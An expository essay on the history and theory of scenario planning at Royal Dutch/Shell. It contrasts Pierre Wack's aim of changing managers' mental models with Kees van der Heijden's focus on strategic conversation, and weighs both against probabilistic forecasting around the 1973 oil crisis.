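# Scenarios as a way to change minds and guide strategic conversation, not to predict

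## Forecasts, scenarios and how Shell came to use both

Organizations use scenario planning to prepare for a future they cannot predict. A team writes a few contrasting stories about how the world around the organization could develop, and managers then ask how their plans would hold up in each. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation (an American research institute that did much of its work for the military) were using versions of the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Shell's version spread furthest. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a short history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, cites a US government estimate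 that about 85% of the scenario studies in one survey followed or adapted Shell's process.

Pierre Wack and Kees van der Heijden both led scenario work at Shell. Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers see the world, and van der Heijden wanted them to improve how an organization discusses its strategy. Both argued that scenarios should not aim to predict, so in their view a scenario can succeed even if the events in it never happen. The opposing view is that decision-makers need to know how likely events are, so anyone who describes the future for them should give probabilities that others can check later.

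### Six terms

Scholars of scenarios often complain about their own vocabulary. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found them openly confused about what "scenario" means. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005), a history that van der Heijden co-wrote, borrows the phrase "methodological chaos" to describe the field. So it helps to define a few terms at the start.

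A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is. For example, in the summer of 1981 the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that US gross national product would grow by 2.1% in 1982. (It fell by 1.8%. The example comes from Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, his own account of the early work at Shell.)

A *probability judgment* is a forecast expressed as a number between 0% and 100%. In the early 1970s, for example, Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance that any given oil province, taken alone, would yield the reserves needed from it to meet demand in 1985.

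*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If those staff had given each of a hundred prospects a 30% chance, and about thirty had succeeded, they would have been well calibrated. A single prospect would show very little, since a 30% chance is compatible with either success or failure.

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, usually one of a small set. In "Sustainable World", one of two scenarios that Shell's planners wrote in 1989, the environment dominates politics, the energy business grows slowly and the industry rebuilds itself around clean fuels. The planners claimed only that this could happen and that the steps leading to it made sense, so nobody at Shell had to believe that it would happen.

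A *mental model* is a person's picture of how the world works, which they use to interpret events and choose actions. Wack summed up the prevailing model at Shell around 1970 as a list of actions: explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets.

A *predetermined element* is a future consequence of something that has already happened or is almost certain to happen. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the river can then expect a flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

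The Ganges example is itself a confident forecast. Wack thought poorly of forecasting as a basis for corporate strategy, but he still used it, only for the parts of the future whose causes were already in place. He warned that even there a planner could go wrong by observing the facts badly. He objected to people who treated the rest of the future as if it were already determined.

### Building scenarios by intuitive logics

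The standard way of building scenarios is called "intuitive logics", and Chermack and colleagues trace it to Wack and to the American strategist Herman Kahn. A team first identifies the forces that drive change in its surroundings, such as demand for a product or the interests of a foreign government. It then separates what is settled from what is uncertain and picks out the uncertainties that would matter most. It writes a few contrasting stories around those uncertainties, each with its own chain of cause and effect, and works out what each would mean for the organization. Often the team discovers something it had missed and starts again. The method is intuitive in that people choose and connect the forces by judgment and argument rather than by estimating equations.

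In a simple early exercise at Shell Française, Shell's French company, Wack and his colleagues built scenarios from two large uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market, which favored national companies, or leave it alone. With two possible outcomes for each, they had four scenarios. Many consultants still teach this two-by-two grid as *the* Shell method, although Wilkinson and Kupers say it was never central to the practice at Shell. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) lists it among more than two dozen techniques. Wack himself found that merely combining obvious uncertainties did little to help managers.

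The number of scenarios in a set affects how managers use it. Shell's team began with six or seven, which were too many to keep in mind. By the mid-1970s it was commonly writing three, and managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess, which turned the set back into a forecast. From 1989 the team usually wrote two. It also generally avoided saying which scenario it thought more likely.

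### Kahn's stories and Newland's cubicle

In the late 1940s, Kahn, a defense analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, one of his Hollywood acquaintances, suggested the name "scenarios", according to the business journalist Art Kleiner in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003). Kahn left RAND in 1961 and formed the Hudson Institute to sell his methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), a history that draws on Wack's papers and British government archives.

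It is not entirely clear how numerical Kahn's method was. Turnbull says he replaced statistics with metaphors and historical parallels, but Wilkinson and Kupers say the American school came to rate how likely its outcomes were. They say a French school, which developed at the same time around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, focused on what ought to happen. The Shell planners who studied both schools asked that a scenario be plausible, but did not consider how probable or desirable it was.

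The first of those planners was Ted Newland, a former Royal Air Force pilot who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria. In 1965 Jimmy Davidson, head of economics and planning for Shell's exploration and production division, picked him to start an activity called Long-Term Studies in London. Newland later remembered "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" and an instruction to think about the future, with little indication of what anyone wanted from him. He went to Kahn's seminars and imitated Kahn's approach in a study of the oil business up to 2000.

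### Six years of "more of the same"

In the same year, with much more fanfare, Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery (UPM), a worldwide system for planning the whole chain of the business, from the oil field through the tanker and the refinery to the gas station. It covered six years, the first in detail and the next five in broad lines. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes a computerized linear-programming model that produced five-year forecasts, while Turnbull describes an econometric model that staff worked with calculators and paper ledgers. The five-year forecasts may well be the same six-year plan, counted without its detailed first year. Either way, the planners extended recent trends and laid out Shell's growth to fit. Wack wrote that managers had, without noticing, designed the system for a familiar world of "more of the same".

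One weakness was the six-year planning horizon. According to Wack, a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off its cost. A refinery that managers approved based on a six-year plan would therefore open around when the plan ended and have to recover its cost in years that nobody had examined.

When Shell's planners examined those years, Newland calculated that by 2000 the world would need an additional 110 million barrels of oil a day. He thought the industry probably could not supply them without provoking serious political tension. The oil-producing countries were growing more assertive and might nationalize their oil. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, in an exercise called Horizon Year Planning, and the results agreed with the earlier work. Spare capacity to produce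 crude oil would soon almost disappear, so the Middle East would have to make up the difference between supply and demand. But governments there had good reasons to limit production, including the wish to make their one valuable resource last. The market, which had long favored buyers, would therefore soon favor sellers.

Extending a trend cannot reveal this sort of change. A line showing demand for oil rising every year doesn't show whether the people who own the oil will want to keep meeting that demand. A company that missed the change and kept building for growth would end up huge, committed and slow to adapt, which Wack compared to being a dinosaur.

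He argued from this that forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not. They work while the world stays much the same but fail when a major shift comes, which is when companies most need a warning. He concluded that companies should stop looking for better forecasters and make uncertainty part of their reasoning.

This is a strong argument against planning on a single extended trend, but a weaker one against using probabilities. Wack reports the 2.1% growth forecast for 1982 as a single figure, and its failure does not show that an estimate of the chance of a recession would have been useless. Shell did have some discouraging experience with probabilities, though. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), a memoir by Shell's former chief economist, describes a January 1971 paper that took a "probabilistic approach" to oil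 revenues and allowed for no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The price reached about $13 that year. But the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was only $6.15. The best figure in Jefferson's account is a guess of $10 to $12, which he says he gave to Shell's chairman, Sir David Barran, before joining the company. This is one man's recollection after fifty years, but it suggests that a narrow view of the future can spoil both forecasts and scenarios.

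### Wack, van der Heijden and the two tests

Pierre Wack (1922–1997) was a French economist and former magazine editor who became head of planning at Shell Française. He had a serious interest in Eastern philosophy, and in 1961 he spent five weeks at the ashram of Swami Prajnanpad, a teacher in Bengal. He believed Prajnanpad had taught him to "see", meaning to perceive reality directly instead of speculating about it. He met Kahn and Newland in the mid-1960s, and in 1971 he moved to London to join Newland in Shell's Group Planning department, where Davidson wanted someone who could get the attention of the most senior executives. Jefferson, who disagreed with Wack on much, calls his presentation skills "formidable". Wack directed the department's business environment division until 1981, retired from Shell in 1982 and then taught scenario planning at Harvard Business School.

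Fosbrook (2017) argues in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, a dissertation on the history of the method, that former colleagues and business journalists created the legend of Wack as a visionary, largely after the fact, and that any direct link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success is questionable. Turnbull welcomes this challenge to the legend but holds, based on Wack's papers, that his work did influence the company.

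Shell switched to scenario planning gradually. In 1971 its planners experimented with scenarios while the company kept using the UPM. In 1972 Shell extended scenario planning to its central offices and some large national companies, and in 1973 it recommended the method throughout the group and phased out the UPM. Forecasting continued after the UPM ended. Wack's team put figures on prices and volumes in its scenarios, and for the 2007 round its successors built a model of the entire world energy market. Wilkinson and Kupers consider such numbers essential because they expose inconsistencies in a story and because engineers tend to dismiss a story without them. They also warn that a large model can lock its users into old assumptions, which was the original complaint about the UPM.

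Kees van der Heijden took over Shell's scenario team in 1988. Top management had largely ignored the scenarios for much of the decade, and one explanation was that the team had failed to listen to executives' concerns. He decided that the planners needed to interview Shell's leaders at length before writing anything, and these structured interviews soon became standard practice. His book *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* (1996) and Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) did the most to popularize Shell's approach. Schwartz had run the team in the early 1980s.

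Work on scenarios is divided over whether to judge them by how well they describe the future or by how they affect the people who use them. This disagreement was already present at Shell after the oil embargo of October 1973. Prices shot up, as the planners had warned they might, and colleagues congratulated them on being right. A member of the team recalled that they answered, "We're not forecasters. We're your 'personal trainers.'" The colleagues were comparing the scenarios with events. If that is the right comparison, the planners should have stated probabilities in advance, so that a scoring rule (a formula that grades probabilities against outcomes) could separate skill from luck. The planners were asking whether Shell's managers had become quicker to notice change and readier to act on it, which could have been true even if the embargo had never happened.

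## Pierre Wack: scenarios should change how managers see the world

Wack made his case in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* covers how the method developed up to the 1973 oil embargo, and its sequel, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, discusses short-term scenarios. He argued that managers act on the picture of the world they already hold. Even the best description of the future therefore does little for a company until it changes that picture.

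### Good forecasters, four large errors

Wack doubted that better forecasters would help, partly because American economic forecasting already had some of the best people and techniques in any field. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had followed the best-known forecasters since 1970. They did quite well for more than half of the period but made four large errors, missing the recession that followed the 1973 oil shock, the jump in inflation in 1978 and 1979, the strength of the recovery in 1980, and the depth of the recession in 1982.

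Another of his examples is a 1978 forecast by a major oil company that was well respected for this sort of work. The company gave a range for world oil demand, and actual demand in 1984 was far outside it. Wack concluded that nobody could deduce the right projection from past behavior, because the future had become "a moving target", and that managers should study the forces behind the uncertainty instead. One could also conclude that the company was overconfident and should have given a wider range. Wack also wrote that decision-makers "have a right to know just how uncertain they are", and people who want forecasters to state probabilities would agree.

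### Four scenarios and no decisions

In 1971 Shell's planners gave top management four scenarios. Scenario I was a future without surprises, taken almost whole from the old planning system. In Scenario II the oil-producing governments tripled their tax take in 1975, when their Teheran agreement with the oil companies came up for renegotiation, and economic growth slowed. In Scenario III economies grew only half as fast as in Scenario I. In Scenario IV coal and nuclear power took business away from oil.

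The scenarios covered a wide range of futures and each was internally consistent, but the managers did not know what to do with them. Turnbull likewise finds that a presentation Wack gave in June 1971 had little effect on his colleagues.

Wack did not think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions they had geological theory, surveys, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk, but they had nothing similar for the scenarios. A manager who hears that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years still doesn't know what would push the price one way or the other, or what signs to look for.

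Wack called scenarios like these "first-generation". They put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knows about. Planners could use them to learn how the parts of the oil business fit together, but he did not expect managers to act on them. He thought managers needed what he called *decision scenarios*, which start from the managers' own concerns. These explain the forces at work and which outcomes those forces have already determined, so that managers revise the assumptions behind their decisions.

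This also differs from sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one number in a plan, such as demand, and leaves the rest alone. Wack held that in the real world something else always changes too, according to the website Futurescreening (2015), which summarizes Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons's study of his papers. If the price of oil doubles, for instance, the producing countries earn more from each barrel, and some then have less reason to pump.

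### Why producers might leave oil in the ground

To build decision scenarios, the planners studied the governments that owned the oil, the countries that bought it and the companies in between. For each producing country they estimated how much oil it had and how much money it could usefully spend, which Wack called its "absorptive capacity".

The planners expected Iran to find more oil than it pumped for five years and then pump more than it found for the next five. Its reserves, measured in years of production, would shrink quickly in all four of the 1971 scenarios. The planners concluded that Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and would try to raise the price instead, perhaps by cutting production. They saw nothing anti-Western in this and thought they would have done the same in Iran's position.

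Saudi Arabia had more oil than it needed to sell. The oil companies expected it to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn more than the government could sensibly spend. Inflation and devaluation would reduce the value of money in the bank, so oil in the ground could be the better investment. The Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, said much the same in February 1972.

The planners sorted the exporters by these two measures and found no country with both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for funds, but its reserves were limited. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had large reserves but didn't need the money. Wack wrote that if Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, demand might have grown as Scenario I assumed.

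Meanwhile, the importing countries' oil imports had long grown by about a million barrels a day each year, and then by about two million. The planners expected much larger increases from the mid-1970s. In the United States, natural gas production leveled off in 1972 because regulation held down the price. Companies were not developing coal because they expected nuclear power to replace it, but too few nuclear plants were running. Imported oil would have to fill the gap. In Japan, demand for oil was growing by some 20% a year.

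A manager who doubted the planners' conclusion could now say which step in their reasoning he thought was wrong, which he couldn't do with the first-generation scenarios. He might think, for example, that the Saudis would find ways to spend the money.

### The six scenarios of September 1972

In September 1972 Wack presented the results to Shell's top management. People who were there recalled an "enthralling three-hour performance", according to the company's fortieth-anniversary history of its scenarios (Shell, 2013). He drew the future as a river that forked into two streams, each of which divided into three.

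| Scenario | What happens | The planners' view of it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Oil runs short around 1975, and private enterprise deals with the problem | Part of the most likely family |
| A2 | Oil runs short around 1975, and governments intervene | Part of the most likely family |
| A3 | Oil runs short around 1975, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows | Part of the most likely family |
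| B1 | Some ten years of low economic growth keep demand down to the available supply | Implausible: a boom was starting, and governments would not accept the unemployment |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions to each other, and the world muddles through | Artificial: they could not justify it rationally |
| B3 | Supply grows fast enough to avoid any major change | Would take three miracles at once |

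The A family came from the analysis of producers and consumers. The planners wrote the B family to challenge colleagues who believed that there would somehow be enough oil. They worked out what would have to happen for these colleagues to be right, rather than simply telling them they were wrong.

Wack called B3, the future in which Shell could carry on much as before, the "three-miracles" scenario. First, the industry would have to find enough oil in all the major regions. Second, governments with more money than they could spend would have to keep emptying their oil fields for the benefit of foreign consumers. Third, because B3 left no spare capacity, there could be no war in the Middle East, no natural disaster and no unexpected surge in demand.

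The exploration miracle can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Shell's exploration staff, who gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding enough oil, thought that the chance of success everywhere was very small. Wack does not give the number of provinces. But B3 required 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada, so suppose that there were three. If they were independent, meaning that success in one would not make success in another any more or less likely, the chance of success in all three would be:

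0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The provinces may not have been independent, however. Better surveying equipment, for example, would help everywhere. Suppose there was an even chance that conditions for exploration would be good, giving each province a 50% chance, and an even chance that they would be bad, giving each a 10% chance. Each province would still have a 30% chance overall, but the chance of success in all three would now be:

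(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.063, or 6.3%

If the three provinces always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success in all three would be 30%. But if a big discovery in one province led companies to stop looking in the others, the chance would fall below 2.7%, and could even be zero.

B3 also needed the other two miracles, the political one and the run of luck. Suppose a manager generously gave each an even chance, independent of everything else. B3 would then have about a 0.7% chance if the provinces were independent, and a 7.5% chance if they always succeeded or failed together. Wack's phrase "clearly an impossibility", which he wrote about the production targets, is too strong, but B3 was a poor basis for a company's plans under any of these assumptions.

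Wack used the three miracles to show managers how unlikely it was that several things they had assumed without much thought would all happen. This argument alone does not establish the A family, because the planners also had to dismiss B1 and B2. They dismissed B1 with a forecast of economic growth, but kept B2 in the set because, as Wack admitted, the worst does not always happen.

Top management was impressed, which Wack thought was mainly because of the B family. It extended scenario planning to more of the company and decided to informally warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The large companies that refined and sold oil then tested their strategies against two of the A scenarios and used B2 as a check.

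### Microcosm and macrocosm

The team then presented the scenarios to the next level of managers in long meetings that seemed to go well. But over the following months it became clear that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were preparing for the A scenarios. Wack does not explain how he counted, so this is probably an insider's estimate. The planners had even less success with governments, and came to expect them to react only after a crisis had begun.

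The result shocked Wack, and he explained it with two terms. A manager's *microcosm* is his mental model, and the *macrocosm* is the real world. Wack wrote that what people call a manager's good judgment is really a match between his microcosm and the macrocosm. A company has a microcosm too. During a sabbatical in Japan, Wack noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor saw the steel market differently. Each behaved rationally given its view, but they had different priorities.

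This explains how a manager at Shell could follow the presentation with interest and then go back to ordering tankers. In his experience, demand for oil had always grown quickly, and if he ordered a tanker too early, a year or two of normal growth would put it to use. The presentation hadn't changed that belief, so the order still looked sensible. Unless the planners could influence beliefs of this kind, Wack wrote, their scenarios would be "like water on a stone".

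Wack therefore changed his goal. Until then, the team had tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass it when it later compared them with reality, which is roughly a forecaster's aim. Now it wanted managers to question their own model of reality and change it when necessary. Wack called this "re-perceiving" (the noun is *reperception*). He thought planners could discredit an old view and supply good material for a new one, but managers had to build the new view themselves, from the parts they thought relevant to their own business.

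### The rapids and the two phantoms

According to Wack, the team regarded the disruption as predetermined when it prepared its 1973 scenarios. The planners did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how governments and companies would react. "But we knew it would happen," he wrote. He believed plans had to be based on the more predictable parts of the business environment. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, later developed this point by studying how people talk while they build scenarios.

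Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The company would leave the calm upper river and enter "the rapids", a period of rising oil prices, limits on production, slower growth and higher inflation, before reaching a new habitat. The planners dropped the whole B family of scenarios. But in early 1973 economies were growing faster than at any time since the Korean War, and many executives did not want to stop building refineries and tankers.

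For these executives the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions. One delayed the disruption by five years, the time it took to build an oil facility, and the other by fifteen, the time it took to pay for one. The phantoms let Shell measure its "regret", meaning what it would lose if it prepared for a disruption that came much later. A manager thinking of canceling a refinery, for instance, could compare the profit he would give up if demand kept growing until 1978 with the cost of an idle refinery if the disruption came in 1975. Unless one loss was much larger than the other, he would still need some idea of how likely the delay was.

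The planners also worked out what the disruption would mean for different parts of the company. They told managers in exploration and production that they would soon lose most of their concessions, and told refiners, shippers and marketers that theirs would soon be a low-growth industry. Because the planners expected each country to respond differently, with West Germany relying more on the market and France more on the state, they advised Shell to let its national companies make more of their own decisions.

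Wack wrote this twelve years later, and his account may be neater than the events. Jefferson says that "the Rapids" entered the scenarios in October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits the name to a colleague, Gareth Price. Jefferson also describes a paper that the planners issued in May 1973, written largely by Guy Jillings, which presented a single scenario of serious trouble in the oil market. The planners conceded that this was "an extreme assumption". They would probably not have called it that if they had known the disruption would happen, although they may have meant only its severity.

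### How much depended on a prediction

Turnbull describes a retreat to a monastery at Lurs, in France, where Wack and Newland decided to frustrate Shell's executives for four or five days until the tension reached a breaking point. Wack believed that they could then influence the executives' subconscious minds, and Turnbull compares the technique to that of a cult. Wilkinson and Kupers quote Newland as saying of scenario work, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* treats the scenarios as tools of influence, meant to convince Western governments as well as Shell's own managers that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. Such methods could spread a mistaken view as easily as a correct one, so it matters whether Wack's view was correct.

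It also matters by his own standard. If good judgment is a match between microcosm and macrocosm, a new microcosm is better than the old one only if it is closer to the truth. If oil had stayed cheap and plentiful throughout the 1970s, the managers whom Wack had persuaded to stop building refineries would have been worse off for changing their minds. His work could succeed without any particular scenario in the A family coming true, but the whole family assumed that oil would become scarce and expensive within a few years, and that assumption had to be right. So the reperception he wanted depended on a prediction, even though he left the timing open.

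The planners correctly predicted that oil prices would rise. According to Shell, crude went from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 in a matter of weeks. The A scenarios put the disruption in 1975, about two years too late, and were much further off on the size of the price rise. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira, writing in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf, 2014), finds that the planners expected Gulf crude to double to $5 by 1975 and reach $7 or $8 by 1985. Kleiner wrote in strategy+business that they had warned of prices as high as $10, but this is hard to reconcile with Madureira's figures or with the $6.15 ceiling in the January 1973 scenario book.

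Some of the planners' reasoning was weaker than their conclusion. They had doubted that the producing countries could spend much more money quickly without economic trouble. Madureira calls this a misperception, and Jefferson says that even the countries with large surpluses had no serious problem recycling them, though his colleagues on the scenario team had expected one. Saudi Arabia also increased its oil output before the crisis, from 3.2 million barrels a day in January 1970 to 8.3 million in September 1973. Libya and Kuwait did restrict production, as Wack's analysis would suggest, but Madureira traces this partly to worries about damage to Libya's oil fields and a dispute over the size of Kuwait's reserves.

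Historians and economists still disagree about what caused the price rise. Some economists argue that rising demand had already made the old contract prices too low, so most of the increase was a delayed correction. If so, Wack's team had identified the main cause. Other writers stress the decisions of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Saudi Arabia's King Faisal to support a war against Israel and to use oil as a weapon. If these writers are right, the planners were partly lucky, because they had given political events a small role.

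James Akins, director of fuels and energy at the US State Department, reached a similar conclusion without scenarios. He expected a sharp price increase based on recent history and his knowledge of Middle Eastern governments. He found little support in the State Department and even less in the White House, whereas Wack got Shell's top management to act. Perhaps Wack's real achievement was getting people to listen, which was his aim. But an oil company and a government differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence that scenarios made the difference.

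Shell's planners continued to talk about likelihood after the embargo. In October 1974 they issued two long-term scenarios, an optimistic "New Belle Epoque" and a gloomier "World of Internal Contradictions". Jefferson recalls that Wack and Newland took the optimistic one seriously, while the rest of the team thought the gloomier one more realistic. A speaker who presented both scenarios in a talk published by the Boston Fed said that they were more probable than two more extreme ones, and that the Belle Epoque was the more likely of the two. Such opinions are forecasts, but without numbers it is hard to tell afterward whose judgment was better.

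### What the embargo did to the managers

Wack wrote that the events of October 1973 soon made believers of any managers who were still not fully convinced. This admission makes his case hard to assess, because by the end of that year every oil company could see that the old market had gone, whether or not it had used scenarios. If Shell's managers saw the world differently in 1974, the scenarios, the embargo, or both could have been responsible.

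The thirteen months between Wack's presentation and the embargo are better evidence, because managers had the scenarios but the crisis had not yet begun. The only figure for that period is his estimate that no more than a third of the decision centers acted. Even this may overstate the scenarios' effect, since the oil market was visibly tightening and some managers might have prepared anyway.

The embargo came so soon after the redesigned 1973 scenarios, which Wack considered the real success, that there was little time to see how managers would respond to them without a crisis. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, nine months later, which would have been about October, the month of the embargo. Elsewhere they say that the embargo came "mere months" after scenarios that had ruled out business as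 usual.

The scenarios could still have helped by letting managers make sense of the embargo sooner. Wack claimed that Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand already knew what "the rapids" meant, so they could adapt without waiting for instructions from London. Shell says it responded faster than its competitors and gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. To test these claims by the planner and the company, someone would have to compare Shell's decisions in late 1973 and 1974 with those of similar companies that had not used scenarios.

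### The gentle art of re-perceiving

By the time Wack left Shell, he had concluded that scenario planning alone did too little to change "the mental maps of managers", as Kleiner reports in strategy+business. He spent his last year there traveling the world to find out what was missing, and returned with a single diagram labeled "the gentle art of reperceiving". It combined scenarios with a close look at what the company wanted, where it had an advantage over competitors, and which strategies it could pursue. He gave almost the same title to a 1984 manuscript, which he never published in its original form.

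The additions make sense given what had happened at Shell. A manager who comes to expect an oil shortage may see that he should stop building refineries, but he still has to decide what to do with the money. That depends on what his company does well and what its rivals are doing. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Wack, in a later presentation to Shell's directors, compared ordinary corporate planning to a rain dance, which has no effect on the weather but is used to explain everything that happens afterward. Scenarios could easily become a similar ritual if they did not lead to real choices. According to Futurescreening, Chermack and Coons drew a similar lesson from Wack's papers. They saw scenarios as a step toward decisions rather than the finished product, and thought executives should be wary of consultants who sell them as a two-day workshop.

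Shell based a set of workshops on Wack's process but could not sustain them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant than Wack's, but that senior leaders took more ownership of them and they had a far deeper impact.

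## Kees van der Heijden: scenarios should improve an organization's conversation about strategy

Wack's presentation impressed Shell's top managers, but most of the company's decision centers carried on as before. Van der Heijden was more interested in what happens after such a presentation, when people go back to their departments and talk to each other. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, a paper for Global Business Network, the consulting firm he had co-founded, he argues that an organization's strategy comes out of its *strategic conversation*, the continuing talk in meetings and corridors through which people compare what they have noticed and work out what to do about it. A planner who wants to change the strategy therefore has to change this conversation, which involves far more people than the few executives who saw Wack's presentation.

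He contrasts this with a "rationalistic" approach, in which a decision-maker predicts the environment, lists the possible strategies, scores each one, and carries out the one with the highest score. It assumes that every strategic question has one best answer, and that people think first and act afterward. Van der Heijden rejects the first assumption partly because he believes nobody can justify a probability for a unique event. He disputes the second by citing scholars who studied executives at work. Henry Mintzberg found that executives preferred conversation to reading and small decisions to grand designs, and James Brian Quinn found that companies rarely wrote down their full strategy in one place.

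Those studies describe how executives behave, and executives might still do better with a more formal procedure. But the studies help explain how a planner can persuade the board and change very little. If a company's strategy is mostly the sum of many small choices, most of the people who make them were not at the board meeting.

### Three questions for an oracle

The planners hold interviews before anyone writes a scenario. The interviewer lets the other person lead and listens for what puzzles or worries them. Interviewers often open by asking which three questions the person would put to an oracle. People tend to ask about things they can't work out for themselves, which is what the planners want to find.

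*Strategy Reviews as Learning*, an essay on the website of Arie de Geus, Shell's former head of corporate planning, describes how a consulting unit inside Shell used the technique. Van der Heijden ran the unit with Gareth Price and Graham Galer. They interviewed 15 to 25 people about a business problem that had dragged on for years. The interviewees included people at several levels of the company, outsiders and sometimes customers. Two interviewers attended each session and promised anonymity. They had seven questions but usually needed only four or five to fill an hour or two. The questions included which competitor's business the person would most like to run and what they would like written on their tombstone.

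The consultants then sorted hundreds of pages of notes under three headings. The "natural agenda" was what people thought the organization needed to do. It was usually complete by about the twelfth interview, and it seldom matched the agenda of the management team's meetings. The "axioms" were beliefs that nobody questioned, such as that Shell was only good at big business, which ruled out anything that had to start small. The "dilemmas" were pairs of goals that the company wanted equally but could not pursue together. Half of a team might want to grow the business while the other half wanted to pay off its debts. When the consultants showed such a team that both halves were right, its members could start discussing which goal to pursue first.

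Interviews also have a weakness, since managers cannot report a worry they don't have. In *Professor Kees van der Heijden*, Bradfield recalls a project for a port and cargo company in which no manager mentioned 3D printing, although there was a 3D-printed building less than three miles from their office and the media were widely discussing the technology's likely effects on shipping. The scenario team noticed the gap and gave 3D printing a key role in one scenario. Bradfield, who trained under van der Heijden, presents this as a benefit of interviewing, but the interviews helped only because the interviewers knew something the managers had missed.

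### From hunches to stories

Van der Heijden explains why this works by drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for what a child cannot yet do alone but can manage with a few suggestions from a teacher. Later psychologists called this help *scaffolding*. Van der Heijden applies both ideas to managers. Some of what they know is codified, meaning they can state it and see how it fits together. The rest is tacit, made up of observations that seem important but don't connect to anything. A manager who says he doesn't understand today's teenagers has probably noticed several things about them that he can't explain.

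On this account, scenarios are useful only when they deal with that half-understood material. A team that writes down what the organization has already codified tells people what they know, but if it goes too far beyond what they have noticed, they treat the result as science fiction. The planners therefore try to draw out people's loose observations and invite outsiders who understand the area where the group's knowledge is patchy. Wack called these outsiders "remarkable people".

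A story line then ties the observations together, and the need to make it coherent draws out more of what people know. Suppose a group writes a story in which two political parties seem headed for a violent conflict but avoid it. The group has to explain how, and a member may remember a fact about one of the parties that had never seemed relevant.

Stories may also affect what people notice later. Van der Heijden and de Geus both rely on the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar, who proposed that the brain constantly makes plans for the future, stores them and uses them to filter what the senses take in. De Geus (1990), in *Stockton Lecture*, gives the example of a Frenchman driving through London when the radio news mentions a walkout at Dover. Most drivers wouldn't hear it, but he does, because he plans to catch a ferry from Dover that night. De Geus thinks that a company with a single plan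 will miss most signals of change for the same reason. However, Ingvar's hypothesis was about individual brains, and applying it to companies is an analogy.

Burt's 2010 study gives this account some empirical support. He found that discussion during scenario building led people to see the significance of past events, which they had observed at the time but not understood. Wack had explained reperception mainly through the analysis of what was already bound to happen, whereas in Burt's study it came from people talking about what had already happened. This is close to what one would expect from van der Heijden's theory, since he wanted stories to connect loose observations, such as events that people have seen but can't explain.

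Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, go further and propose changes to the intuitive-logics method that would make learning from history central to it. They also warn that some important future events may have no precedent. Another risk is that groups can convince themselves of a neat but false explanation of the past, which may feel as insightful as a true one.

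### The business idea

Van der Heijden complains that many scenario workshops leave people excited about the outside world but unsure what it has to do with them. Wack had reached a similar conclusion by the end of his time at Shell. Van der Heijden's remedy is to add a model of the organization itself. He calls this model the *business idea*, a diagram of how the organization succeeds, and it has to form a loop. The organization does something for its customers that competitors cannot easily copy, customers pay more for it than it costs to provide, and the organization spends the surplus on maintaining whatever makes it hard to copy.

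One of his examples is a small oil refiner that competes with international companies in a local market. Gasoline is much the same whoever sells it, so the refiner has to be the cheapest supplier. Its refinery is closer to customers than its competitors' are, which saves money because crude oil costs less to ship than refined products. A nearby producer supplies crude of consistent quality, which also saves money. But these advantages count only if the refinery runs at full capacity, so the company spends its profits on sales outlets and its reputation. The diagram also shows that if the company expanded, it would have to sell to customers farther away, and its advantage would shrink.

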